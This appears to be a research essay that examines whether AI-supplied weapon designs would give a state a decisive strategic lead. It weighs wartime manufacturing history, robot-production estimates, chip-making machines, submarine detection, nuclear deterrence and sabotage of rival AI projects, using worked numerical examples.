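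Christiano also says that for several years atomic bombs cost about as much as conventional explosives of equal power. This seems to be wrong. The figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group, whose *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* compares a $25 million bomb with $21 million of TNT. But it assumes a bomb of 200 kilotons. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the early bombs at 20 kilotons, which agrees with the official stockpile figures. The costs per ton of explosive power are then

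TNT: $21,000,000 / 200,000 = $105

atomic bomb: $25,000,000 / 20,000 = $1,250.

The atomic bomb was about 12 times as expensive, even without the cost of developing it.

Cost per ton is a poor measure of military value, though, because aircraft and crews made up most of the cost of bombing a city. Christiano therefore also compares the cost per death, using an estimate of £5,000 for conventional firebombing, or about $20,000 at the wartime exchange rate. If the two bombs dropped on Japan killed 200,000 people, the $1.83 billion spent on the Manhattan Project comes to about $9,000 per death. On these rough figures, the atomic bomb already cost less per death in 1945, with all its development costs included.

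Speed may matter more than either cost. A commenter on the post proposes measuring the time needed to destroy each target, since one aircraft could now do what had taken a whole campaign. By that measure, the change in 1945 was very abrupt, but it applied only to as many targets as there were bombs.

### Whether the lead was decisive

Christiano tentatively concludes that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would give a decisive strategic advantage, but that a two-year lead would not. Some commenters argue that the United States had such an advantage and chose not to use it. They attribute the small postwar stockpile to that choice, reasoning that a country determined to dominate the world would have continued wartime production. If factories had built 43 bombs a year from 1946, as they did in 1948, the United States would have had 88 by the end of 1947 instead of 13.

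That is a fair objection to judging the lead by the actual stockpile, but it is less clear that 88 bombs would have been enough. A defender of the decisive view thinks about a dozen well-maintained bombs could have forced a surrender in 1948 by destroying capitals and the main centres of war production. The Harmon committee, however, doubted that attacks on seventy cities would defeat the Soviet Union. Japan surrendered after two bombs, but it had already lost its navy and most of its trade, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it.

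A member of Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book similarly argues that losing a few more cities might not have made Stalin surrender, since the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. But Germany took months to do that damage, which gave Soviet factories time to move east. They would not have had that time if dozens of atomic bombs had fallen within a few weeks.

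Preventing a Soviet bomb would have been easier than dominating the world, but it would still have required finding the plants or occupying the country, and being willing to kill millions of people in peacetime. Most governments would not be prepared to do that, so a lead that depends on it would not be decisive for them.

The evidence best fits an American lead that was too small to be decisive in the first three years but might have become decisive if the United States had kept building at full speed. The United States kept its advantage after the first Soviet test. When the Soviet Union first dropped an atomic bomb from an aircraft, in October 1951, the United States had more than 400 bombs by either count, assuming steady production that year. Its numerical lead was therefore much larger two years after its monopoly ended than during most of the monopoly.

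## Wartime factories and AI-directed manufacturing

The United States had few atomic bombs in 1947 partly because it had not tried to make more. A state that wants a weapon in large numbers usually has to wait for its factories, as Ukraine did with interceptor drones and China with jet engines. An oracle might also shorten that wait by advising factories on how to make things as well as what to make. The Second World War shows how fast production can grow without such advice. American factories built 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*, so annual output doubled about every nine months.

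### Willow Run

Willow Run, near Detroit, was the Ford Motor Company's B-24 bomber plant. Another company, Consolidated, had designed the B-24 and was already building it in California, so Ford started with a working aircraft and access to the people who made it. In January 1941 Ford's head of manufacturing, Charles Sorensen, visited Consolidated and spent the night sketching a plant that would finish one bomber an hour. Ford took just over three years to reach that rate. Most of the dates below come from Sherman and Shackman, in *Willow Run's Glory Days*.

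| Event | Date | Months after groundbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Ford breaks ground | April 1941 | 0 |
| Production begins | November 1941 | 7 |
| First complete bomber | September 1942 | 17 |
| 31 bombers in a month | January 1943 | 21 |
| 190 bombers in a month | June 1943 | 26 |
| 453 bombers in a month | March or April 1944 | 35–36 |

The B-24 needed a lot of work before Ford could mass-produce it. Consolidated fitted the major parts individually, so no two aircraft were quite the same, and it had no blueprints that Ford could use. Ford's engineers spent four months making their own, producing five miles of drawings a day, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*. Another 900 people designed the tooling, which included more than 30,000 dies for pressing metal into shape. Ford also simplified parts. Consolidated's landing-gear pivot had nearly a hundred welds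 that each needed an X-ray, and Ford replaced it with three large castings.

An oracle could have supplied the drawings, the tooling designs and the simpler pivot on the first day. But Ford was putting up the building while this design work was under way, so having the designs earlier might have saved less than four months. Workers would still have had to make 30,000 dies.

Advice might have helped more during the 18 months between the first bomber and full output. According to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, frequent design changes caused much of the trouble in that period because Ford had built the assembly line for a fixed design and had to alter it each time. A flawless design would have prevented the changes made to correct mistakes, but not those made in response to new conditions at the front.

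The plant also struggled to keep its workers. In one month it hired 2,900 people and lost 3,100. By early 1942 there were no rooms to rent within fifteen miles, but the first large dormitories did not open until early 1943. An oracle could have predicted the housing shortage, but the prediction might not have changed much, because Henry Ford opposed building homes for the workers and gave in only under federal pressure.

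### Liberty ships and learning curves

Liberty ships were standard cargo ships, and 16 American yards delivered 2,580 of them during the war. Workers welded large sections together on land, and cranes then lifted them onto the hull. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) gives these figures for the four largest yards.

| Yard | First ship (days) | Last ship (days) | First ship (labour hours) | Last ship (labour hours) |
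|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 273 | 48 | 1,735,000 | 475,000 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 159 | 27 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 244 | 40 | 1,199,000 | 465,000 |
| Oregon | 253 | 25 | 1,058,000 | 530,000 |

A learning curve describes how the work per unit falls as a factory makes more units. In its usual form, each doubling of total output cuts the work by the same percentage. In the Liberty yards, each doubling cut labour hours per ship by between 12 and 24%. If the first ship takes 1.2 million hours and each doubling saves 12%, then

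hours for ship number n = 1,200,000 × 0.88^(log₂ n).

| Ship | Doublings | Labour hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1,200,000 |
| 2nd | 1 | 1,056,000 |
| 8th | 3 | 818,000 |
| 64th | 6 | 557,000 |
| 256th | 8 | 432,000 |

Half of the improvement comes by the eighth ship. If an oracle taught the yard on the first day everything it would otherwise have learned by the 256th ship, the first ship would need 36% as much labour. The total for all 256 would fall by only 18%, from about 135 million hours to 110 million. If labour per ship fell 24% with each doubling of output, the saving would be 38%. Such advice would therefore help most when a state urgently needed its first few dozen units. An oracle might also save more labour by teaching methods that the yard would never have discovered.

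It's not clear how much of the wartime improvement was learning. Thompson studied Calship's records and found that the first approved investments were only a third of the eventual total. The rest paid for things like bigger cranes and automatic welding equipment. Workers also started the first ships before the yard was complete. Perhaps half of the later productivity growth came from low productivity on the first dozen or so ships.

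Quality fell as well. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, which Thompson blames on poor supervision and on bonuses for fast work. After accounting for all of these causes, Thompson found almost no productivity gain at Calship left to attribute to learning. The journal version, published four years later as Thompson (2001), is more cautious. It reports that including the new data on equipment changes estimates of learning, and that part of the productivity gain came at the expense of quality.

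Managers may have learned from experience which equipment to buy. Thompson counters that the large investments followed sudden increases in orders, such as those after Pearl Harbor. But some of the spending probably did reflect learning, since a senior shipping official told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted". With superhuman advice, the yards could have known in 1941 which cranes to order, but someone would still have had to build the cranes.

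Evidence from other industries suggests that experience played a larger role. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) attribute about half of the fall in costs across more than 500 American military products to experience. The other half was associated with the passage of time, regardless of how much a factory had produced. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) found that productivity gains were largest in the aircraft plants with the tightest capacity. Those plants improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. An oracle could advise on all three, but managers under pressure made these changes without one, so a crash programme might get many of the same gains from ordinary managers.

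### AI directing human workers

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar think AI could speed up production far more than this. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, describes three stages: AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally extremely small machines build things almost atom by atom.

The first stage needs only advice, so an oracle could bring it about. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and the AI would tell each one what to do next. Unlike the visiting experts at China's Spey engine factory, the AI could spot mistakes that nobody had reported. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold.

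| Source of the gain | Their estimate | Range they cite |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | 1.5–2 times |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | 1.7–3.7 times |
| More manual workers | 2 times | – |
| Combined | 12 times, rounded to about 10 | – |

The figure for workers comes from studies of people doing similar jobs, mostly manual ones. It depends on the assumption that advice could make an average worker roughly as productive as the best one in 740. Some of that difference must come from strength, dexterity and practice, which advice can't supply quickly. Davidson and Hadshar reply that AI might find better methods than the best workers use today.

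The figure for firms probably overlaps with the one for workers, since a well-run firm is productive partly because it hires and trains good people. Equipment also explains some of the difference. According to Thompson's figures, four Liberty shipyards with above-average productivity had about 50% more crane capacity per building berth than three below-average yards. Davidson and Hadshar make some allowance for equipment, but their figure of 3 is still above the middle of the range.

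The last factor assumes that people whose office jobs AI has taken over would move into factories. They would need training and, more importantly, machines to work with. If labour and machinery contribute equally to output, doubling the workers without adding machines multiplies output by √2, or about 1.4. Using that figure and the low ends of the other two ranges gives

1.5 × 1.7 × 1.4 ≈ 3.6.

Multiplying the high ends gives 2 × 3.7 × 2 ≈ 15. Even the lower result would be a large improvement, about equal to the one the Liberty yards made in labour hours over the whole war.

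Higher output doesn't necessarily deliver the first weapon sooner. In the earlier example of a 144-month weapon programme, a flawless design still left 24 months of tooling and 30 months of ramp-up. If advice made both three times as fast, they would take 18 months in total and the programme would be 8 times faster. But building and testing the prototype would still take 15 months, longer than the 8 months of tooling. A state that waited for the test before starting production would need 15 + 10 = 25 months, making the programme 5.8 times faster. Some factory steps, such as letting a large casting cool, take the same time whoever is in charge.

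### Robots that build robots

In the second stage, robots replace human workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots could at first double about once a year.

The first method asks how long factories would take to produce goods worth as much as their own buildings and equipment. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so the answer is

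5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

The note gives both amounts in billions, which is far too small for the country's whole manufacturing sector, but this doesn't affect the ratio. Its summary table also inverts the formula, dividing output by capital, though the calculation in the text is correct. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that AI management would make the process two to four times faster, which brings the doubling time to about a year or less. They base this factor on the same estimates for workers and firms as the first stage, so any exaggeration in those estimates affects both stages.

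The 2.1-year figure may be too low, because much of what manufacturers make is food, medicine and other goods that can't become part of a factory. Equipment also wears out. If a tenth of it needs replacing each year, replacements use $0.54 trillion of the output, and doubling the equipment with what remains takes 2.6 years, not counting any gain from AI.

The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A human manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night (three times the hours) and was twice as productive would do work worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would earn back its cost in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years to account for building new factories, then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers. The wage is the weak point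 in this estimate, because if robots became plentiful, their work would sell for much less than $240,000 a year and investors would have less reason to pay for more of them.

Near the end, the note gives a vaguer answer, that early doublings would take "a few years". Over ten years, doubling annually would multiply the number of robots by about 1,000, while doubling every three years would multiply it by only 10. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

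American warplane output doubled more than once a year during the war, but manufacturers achieved this by taking workers, materials and car factories from the rest of the economy. Davidson and Hadshar point out that robot makers could do the same at first. Later, robot makers would also have to expand the mines and power stations that supply them. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make, based on learning curves from other industries. Those curves may exaggerate the effect of experience if Lafond and colleagues are right that it caused only half of the wartime fall in costs.

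Robots would also have to become much better at factory work. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. In the Modern War Institute essay, Lavelle thought general-purpose robots too clumsy for much of the work that advanced weapons require. Even a fairly reliable robot would struggle with long jobs. If it got each step right 96% of the time and nobody corrected its errors, it would finish a 20-step job correctly only 0.96²⁰ ≈ 44% of the time.

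### A century of progress in a decade

AI could also speed up the research that leads to better factories and weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument uses a standard economic model in which technology improves at a rate proportional to

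S^0.75 / A^2.4,

where S is the total research effort and A is the level of technology already reached. The 0.75 means that doubling the researchers doesn't double progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Dividing by A^2.4 makes further progress harder as the easier discoveries run out.

To make progress ten times faster, research effort must first rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year, instead of today's 4%, to keep up with the increasing difficulty. Over a decade the total increase is

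21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that. Even in their conservative scenario, once AI systems together match human researchers, research effort grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the conservative scenario still exceeds that a thousandfold.

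They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to advance fastest, and drug development and high-energy physics to lag because those fields depend on slow or expensive experiments. They suggest that researchers could reduce this delay by reusing old data, replacing some experiments with simulations, and spending the equivalent of millions of years of thought on choosing the most useful experiments. They add that governments and companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories.

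Their main reply is that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest one. That is reasonable for technology as a whole, but a particular weapon can't be finished until everything it needs is ready. A century of progress in mathematics would not bring a missile into service if its propellant still had to pass two years of ageing tests. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) makes the related complaint that almost nobody estimates how hard specific technologies would be to build even with very capable AI. It recommends choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do, and working out the time and resources needed.

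The estimated effect of limited equipment also depends heavily on the formula used. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, a million times as much thought, with the same laboratories, increases effective research effort by 1,000,000^0.7, or about 16,000 times. If each experiment instead needed a fixed amount of laboratory time, and the laboratories were already busy, the extra thought would help only by improving the choice of experiments.

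Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools could raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulation of the production line would let engineers test many changes at the same time. Trammell still thinks automated research would probably cause a technological explosion, but doubts that existing models can predict when.

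Flawless design advice would remove many of those rounds of testing, but not the building work. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold acceleration by imagining the Manhattan Project starting in October 1926 and the first bomb falling on Hiroshima three months later. Not counting the xenon shutdown, the plutonium for the Trinity test took about 20 months from the start of construction at Hanford. At ten times the speed, workers would have had to build the reactors, irradiate the uranium and extract the plutonium in two months. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for new power stations and high-tech factories at one to three years, and cite ten months for Tesla's unusually quick plant in Shanghai.

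### Chip-making machines

Some factories have to wait for machines that are extremely hard to make. The most advanced computer chips require machines that print patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Inside each machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and the hot tin gives off the light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum between very smooth mirrors. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells these machines, and it has never been allowed to ship one to China.

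China is therefore trying to build its own EUV lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to chips on sale.

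An oracle could greatly help China build an EUV machine by supplying a complete design, diagnosing faults in the prototype and explaining how to polish the mirrors. But China might first need better polishing and measuring equipment, which would also require precise parts. As a hypothetical example, technicians might need 12 months to build the polishing equipment, 12 to make the mirrors, 18 to assemble and adjust the EUV machine, and 12 to get a chip factory working with it. Each step needs the product of the one before, so the total would be 54 months even if the design were perfect from the first day.

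A state could shorten such a chain by building general-purpose equipment before it knows what the oracle will recommend. Lavelle wants the United States to invest now in factories that can switch quickly between designs, and to keep them running with steady military orders for cheap, short-lived weapons. This could work well for drones and simple missiles, which share many parts and processes, but a flexible drone factory would be little use for making an EUV mirror.

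## Whether a lead in designs becomes a decisive lead

Flexible factories could help a state build a force from a new design sooner, but its rivals would be responding as it did so. How much the state could do with its head start depends on how quickly a rival follows and whether that rival needs a whole force or only a few weapons to deter an attack.

### The leader's free period

The hypothetical weapon from earlier needs 144 months without an oracle. With flawless design advice, the leader tests it at month 15 and has a full force at month 69, or at month 54 if it orders the factory tooling on the first day. These dates count the force as complete when the production ramp-up ends. If a rival first tests its own weapon 48 months after the leader does, about as long as the Soviet Union took to match the American atomic bomb, that test happens at month 63.

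If a few weapons are enough to deter an attack, and the rival can build them almost as soon as its test succeeds, the leader has very little time. A leader that waited for its own test before ordering tooling would still be six months short of a full force when the rival became safe. With early tooling, it would have 63 − 54 = 9 months in which it had a full force and the rival had no deterrent. For a lag of L months, this free period lasts

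15 + L − 54 = L − 39 months with early tooling

15 + L − 69 = L − 54 months without it.

If the rival also needs a full force, it has to equip its own factories first. It would finish at month 117 if it built at the same pace as the cautious leader, so the leader would stay 48 months ahead.

| Rival's lag (months) | Rival's first test (month) | Free period without early tooling (months) | Free period with early tooling (months) | Lead if the rival needs a full force (months) |
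|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 27 | None | None | 12 |
| 34 | 49 | None | None | 34 |
| 48 | 63 | None | 9 | 48 |
| 72 | 87 | 18 | 33 | 72 |
| 120 | 135 | 66 | 81 | 120 |

The median lag for famous weapons since 1906 was at most 34 months. With a lag that short, the leader would have no free period against a rival that needed only a few weapons, unless the leader could act before its own force was complete.

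Those lags arose without oracles. A rival that had no oracle and started from nothing on the day of the leader's test would need 30 months of design and four 15-month cycles to get a working prototype. It would have one at month 105, which would give a leader with early tooling 51 free months. A rival with an equally good oracle could test at month 30. It could also order tooling as soon as it saw the leader's weapon work, with more confidence than the leader had. Its full force would then be ready at month 69, the same month as if the leader had waited for its own test before ordering tooling.

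Secrecy would help the leader. If a rival with an equally good oracle learned of the weapon only at month 54, it could not test its own until month 69, which would give the leader a 15-month lead. But a state would find it hard to hide a whole industry for four and a half years.

A free period also differs from a decisive strategic advantage. Because Bostrom's definition of this advantage is broad, Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a more practical test. A state has this advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and might plausibly be willing to do so. Willingness matters because American leaders were not prepared to use their nuclear monopoly in this way.

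### The Gulf War comparison

In the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could be utterly decisive. He mainly compares such a lead to the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991, when American-led forces drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. He credits the coalition with a 20-to-30-year lead in technology such as guided bombs, stealth aircraft and tank sights. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

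The comparison depends on superintelligence compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times today's pace, a two- or three-year lead would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, but a one-year lead would equal only 10.

But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a state with an oracle might have only drawings. Suppose both sides take 54 months to turn a design into a force. The leader's fielded weapons would eventually be as far ahead as its designs, but nothing would change on the battlefield for the first 54 months. By then its newest drawings would be 45 years more advanced than the weapons leaving its factories. A leader that kept switching to the newest design would never finish tooling for any of them. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would also run robot factories, which goes well beyond design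 advice.

It's also doubtful that technology alone produced the result in 1991. Aschenbrenner says the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers and puts Iraqi deaths at 20,000 to 50,000, against 292 for the coalition. *The Perfect Enemy*, by the political scientist John Mueller, concludes that the Iraqi force was far smaller than the American military officially said, and that probably no more than a few thousand Iraqi soldiers died. If 3,000 died, the coalition killed about ten soldiers for each one it lost, instead of 70 to 170.

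Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argues that advanced technology and Iraqi weakness together decided the Gulf War, whereas the usual explanations credit only one of them. A better tank sight, for example, helps most against a crew that has failed to hide its tank. Biddle thinks that without Iraqi mistakes, coalition losses would probably have met or exceeded the forecasts. Other scholars disputed this account the following year, but if it's right, the same technological lead would achieve much less against a well-trained army.

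Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion about future wars. Advanced AI would widen the gap between modern and unprepared armies but give a smaller advantage over another modern army. Firepower is now so intense that few weapons survive long in battle, so the leading side could fight only as fast as its factories replaced its losses. Weisiger also notes that the United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the governments it wanted.

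### Finding submarines

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks the lead would be decisive even against a country that has them, partly because better sensors could find its missile submarines. These submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to locate, and three NATO countries and Russia rely on them to deter an attack.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives an example in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, sensing would have reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines made its first patrol, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's life.

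The tenfold figure is an assumption, but the example draws on real research. Engineers are using AI to pick out the faint magnetic disturbance that a steel hull causes. Superconductors that work at higher temperatures would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea, but Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough in using AI to find such superconductors.

Better science also has to be turned into working sensors. A sensor that could detect a submarine within 10 kilometres would cover about 314 square kilometres, so covering the world's 360 million square kilometres of ocean would take more than a million of them. Submarines patrol only part of that area, but covering that part would still take a very large number of sensors. If an oracle's design extended the range to 100 kilometres, about 11,500 sensors would cover the whole ocean, so in this case a better design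 could save a great deal of factory time.

Generous and colleagues, whose Los Alamos paper shares an author with OpenAI's, describe a similar danger. They say defence planners assume that weapons programmes and science advance at roughly the same pace, and that AI could make one outpace the other. They add that a gap of several months in AI capabilities could give a massive strategic advantage. This is hard to believe for most weapons, because they take years to build. No state could fill an ocean with sensors in a few months, for example, though a lead that short might matter for a cyber attack.

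### Nuclear deterrence and untestable strikes

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would undo nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade. Fearon compares an intense conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state fighting for its survival will usually bid higher than one seeking an advantage, however good the other side's tanks and drones are.

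To escape this, the leader would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop the ones that survived. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons, and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

If the figure for each weapon were 99.9%, the chance would rise to 82%, which still leaves almost one chance in five that the rival could retaliate. Several submarines could also survive because of a single wrong assumption about where they hide, and the leader might discover the error only during the war.

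Flawless design advice weakens this objection slightly, because the leader's weapons would work as intended. But the strike would still depend on facts the oracle did not have, such as where a captain had decided to take a submarine that night. Fearon notes that no AI could predict a plan that a general chose by tossing a coin. The rival could also build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide small bombs in the leader's country. It could base missile submarines in a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, though moving them there would take substantial work.

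Fearon's other main argument is that turning an idea into a usable force takes a lot of further work. A brilliant plan for drone swarms would still need factories and a thousand small policy decisions, and the armed forces would then have to make thousands more before they could use the swarms in battle. The people making these decisions want different things and often know things that nobody has written down. An oracle could suggest a compromise between a shipyard, a navy and a legislature, but it could not make them accept it. Fearon therefore thinks the largest military gains may go to the state that uses AI to reform its arms industry, which is mainly a political problem.

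This argument applies only to states with nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that the first army to exploit AI might seize disputed territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon also accepts that delays matter, because defenders need time to adapt. A lead in designs could decide such a war without bringing the winner close to world domination.

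### What a disarming strike would require

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale is less confident that deterrence would survive. For a strike to succeed, the attacker would have to delay the order to retaliate, find nearly all the submarines and mobile missile launchers, and have missile defences that can stop whatever is left.

The most feasible version is a surprise attack in peacetime, when only a few of the victim's submarines are at sea and most of its other weapons are in known places. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response.

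Missile defence is a long way from meeting the last condition. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each of 11 incoming missiles, it would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.45⁴) of stopping any given missile, but only about a 63% chance of stopping all 11. Pimpale imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and another 100,000 in orbit. To build the orbital ones in five years, factories would have to make 55 a day from the start.

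Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. Five years is roughly consistent with the 54 months in the earlier example. Two years would also require much faster factories, and Pimpale calls it an open question whether AI can provide them. The preparations involve several huge programmes and would not be complete until the slowest one was finished.

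The defender could respond much more quickly. If it noticed the new satellites, it could use weapons it already had, sending mobile launchers onto the roads and more submarines to sea. Pimpale replies that an attacker with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent another. That is plausible for designs, but the attacker would also have to manufacture what it designed, while the defender might only need to give its forces new orders. The attacker could disguise orbital weapons as something harmless, such as a data centre in space, but one good spy could expose the plan. Pimpale concedes that a clean strike may never become fully reliable.

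### A weapon that needs no factory

Software would avoid most of these production problems. The clearest case is the cyber "wonder weapon" that Mitre, a vice president at RAND, warned a US Senate subcommittee about in 2025. If a state could use such a program after one month and its rivals needed eight months to build something similar, it would have a seven-month lead without any tooling.

A lead in designs would be less useful against a nuclear power than it sounds. Fearon points out that even a successful attack on that country's command systems would have only temporary effects, so the attacker would still need an ordinary force to follow up. Weisiger adds that Russia had every reason to use its best cyber weapons against Ukraine and still didn't disable the country.

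Mitre treats a slower change in the balance of power as a separate problem. As armed forces adopt AI on a large scale, the change might favour those who search over those who hide, or precise weapons over large numbers. Better weapon designs seem more likely to lead to this slower change than to a sudden wonder weapon, since factories deliver new equipment gradually.

### Sabotage and attack before the force is ready

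A rival that expected to lose its deterrent might act before the leader's factories could produce the new designs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage any AI project that might give one country a monopoly on power. A state might begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training, then attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but construction could take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

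Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, find a contradiction in the case for racing to superintelligence. Superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power very suddenly and could overcome nuclear deterrence. But rivals who expected this would have good reason to attack before the project was complete. They might use cyber attacks or conventional weapons, gambling that the war would stay limited.

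Both papers focus on attacks against the AI. Once an oracle has produced the drawings, destroying its data centre no longer stops the weapon. The rival would have to attack the test site, the toolmakers or a critical supplier instead, and it would have up to 54 months to do so. If sabotage delayed the leader's factories by six months, the free period in the 48-month case would shrink from nine months to three.

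Slow production might also make the weaker side less likely to attack. Pruet and colleagues argue that it has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, and much more if they arrive abruptly. Even if a design appears overnight, building a force takes years, which gives the rival time for less dangerous responses.

Much depends on what the rival believes, as Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, emphasises. Suppose a rival government values its independence at 100. It expects that attacking the leader would halve the leader's chance of dominating it, but would also cause it losses of 30, including from retaliation. If it puts that chance at 80%, attacking reduces its expected loss from 80 to 70 (40 + 30), but if it puts the chance at 40%, attacking raises its expected loss from 40 to 50 (20 + 30). An exaggerated report of the leader's progress could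 therefore lead the rival to start a war that it would not have started had the report been accurate.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely this kind of standoff is between the United States and China. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together these give

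0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25, or 25%.

The inputs are personal judgements, but the reasons for doubt are useful. China might fear escalation, find no clear moment to act, or expect to catch up by following quickly. Following quickly looks especially attractive when the lead is in weapon designs, because a rival with a similar oracle could catch up while the leader was still building its force.

### Riding out a rival's lead

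*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND in April, proposes a way to survive such a period without attacking anyone. It says the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' fast-changing weapons. This strategy does not depend on winning the race or slowing it down. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, but it relies on mutual restraint and assurance too, and these require the rival's cooperation.

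A state that is behind in designs needs to keep its old deterrent working until it can match the new weapon. In the 48-month case with early tooling, the old deterrent would have to last nine months longer than the leader expected. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different means of retaliation, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed. If the leader had a 30% chance of defeating each of three independent systems, its chance of defeating all three would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. That figure is probably too low, since an oracle that could find a way to defeat one system might well find ways to defeat the others. Generous and colleagues also warn that building so many alternatives could start an arms race.

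The state would also have to know how much time it had. In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether a rival's AI breakthrough would give it a lasting advantage. For a new weapon, that judgement would depend heavily on how ready the rival's factories were. In the 144-month example, a rival with a flawless design but no tooling would be 54 months from a full force, while one that had finished its tooling would be 30 months away.
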